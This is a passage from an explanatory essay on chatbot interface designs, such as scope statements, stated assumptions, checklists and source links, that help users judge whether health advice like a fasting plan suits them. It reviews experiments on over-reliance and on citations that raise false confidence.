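The other experiment is closer to the problem of fit. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI-written plan for a writing task and a draft based on it. Before deciding whether the draft was ready to use, some people answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the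 most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both seemed to be no better and may have been worse. But people found the questions about changing a step more helpful, so a company that chose a design by asking users which they liked might choose a less effective one.

The fasting plan also depends on the unstated assumption that skipping meals is safe for the reader. A prompt such as "What does this plan assume about your health?" might remind some people of their insulin, but it would not help those who had never learned that insulin matters when fasting.

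The chatbot could instead state its assumptions. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) presents a tool that does this for code, listing the decisions a model made without instructions so that the programmer can confirm or change each one. For personal advice, this is still only a proposal, but an answer about fasting could begin, "I have assumed that you do not take insulin and have never had an eating disorder." Users could correct a wrong assumption in one reply, and others could read on.

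Friction can also be limited to certain topics. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), researchers required an extra click before people could get a model's help on some topics, which changed how often they asked for it. A health chatbot could show a checklist only for topics such as medicines and diets, where one fact about the user often changes the advice. The checklist might still make people less likely to follow good advice as well as bad, as Bo and colleagues found with answers that people had to work out for themselves.

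### Opening the sources

Links are already common in chatbot answers, but few people use them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 people in the US and found that they clicked a source cited in Google's AI summaries in about 1% of visits. People may also go to fewer ordinary websites when they see an AI summary. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites data showing that people clicked a traditional search result in 8% of visits when Google showed a summary and 15% when it did not. In the coffee experiment by Degachi and colleagues, 38 of the 57 participants opened no link, and one explained that they used chatbots "to get information in one place".

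Links can still affect people's decisions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 US adults answered eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as the chatbot when it offered no explanation.

| Chatbot's answer | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
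| Right | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% |

Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Some of this difference may come from the kind of person who opens links. Even the people who opened links usually gave the wrong answer in these cases, although the sources were generally accurate.

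Links also raised people's average confidence when the chatbot was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. This fits research cited in *Epistemic Alignment* (2025), in which citations increased trust even when they were random. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggests that doctors, too, can be more likely to accept a model's wrong advice when citations appear to support it, though the finding comes from a small number of decisions.

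None of these experiments tested whether users could tell if the advice fit them. The sources for the fasting answer would probably only confirm that fasting works, as a web search would. A link to a page about who should not fast would be more useful. If the link text read "Fasting is dangerous for some people on insulin", it would work as a scope statement even for people who never clicked it.

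### Choosing and combining designs

The table compares the designs as ways to help people judge whether a chatbot's advice fits them.

| Design | What the user must do | Evidence | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope statement | Read it and recognise themselves | Drug labels tested for fit; a proposal for chatbots | People skip it or do not apply it to themselves |
| Narrower wording | Work out whether the claim extends to them | One small chatbot test of accuracy | It gives the odds of success but not the exceptions |
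| Stated assumptions | Spot and correct a wrong one | Built for computer code; a proposal for advice | The model omits the assumption that matters |
| Checklist or questionnaire | Enter or tick the right facts | A large drug trial tested fit; the short chatbot version is a proposal | People click through, or their condition is missing |
| Tick or stop sign | Share their health history | A laboratory test of fit with invented patients; no working app | Outdated records produce a false tick |
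| First judgement or search for assumptions | Think and write before accepting the answer | Mixed results on accuracy and writing | It takes effort and cannot supply a fact the user never knew |
| Source links | Open and read them | Tested for accuracy | Few people open them, and they can add false confidence |

Developers could combine several of these measures. In *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, Stanley and Lettie (2024) list safeguards for six stages of a conversation, from processing the user's question to presenting the answer. They compare the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice may cover.

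A second safeguard adds little if the people who miss the first also miss the second. Suppose a scope statement alerts 60% of the people a fasting plan does not suit, and a checklist also alerts 60%. If missing one were independent of missing the other, the two together would alert 84%. But someone who skims past a warning may also tick "none of these" without reading. If exactly the same people missed both, the total would still be 60%, and the checklist would add effort for everyone. A second safeguard should therefore work differently from the first. For example, a chatbot with access to medical records could check them for insulin, which would protect even a user who had ignored both the warning and the checklist.
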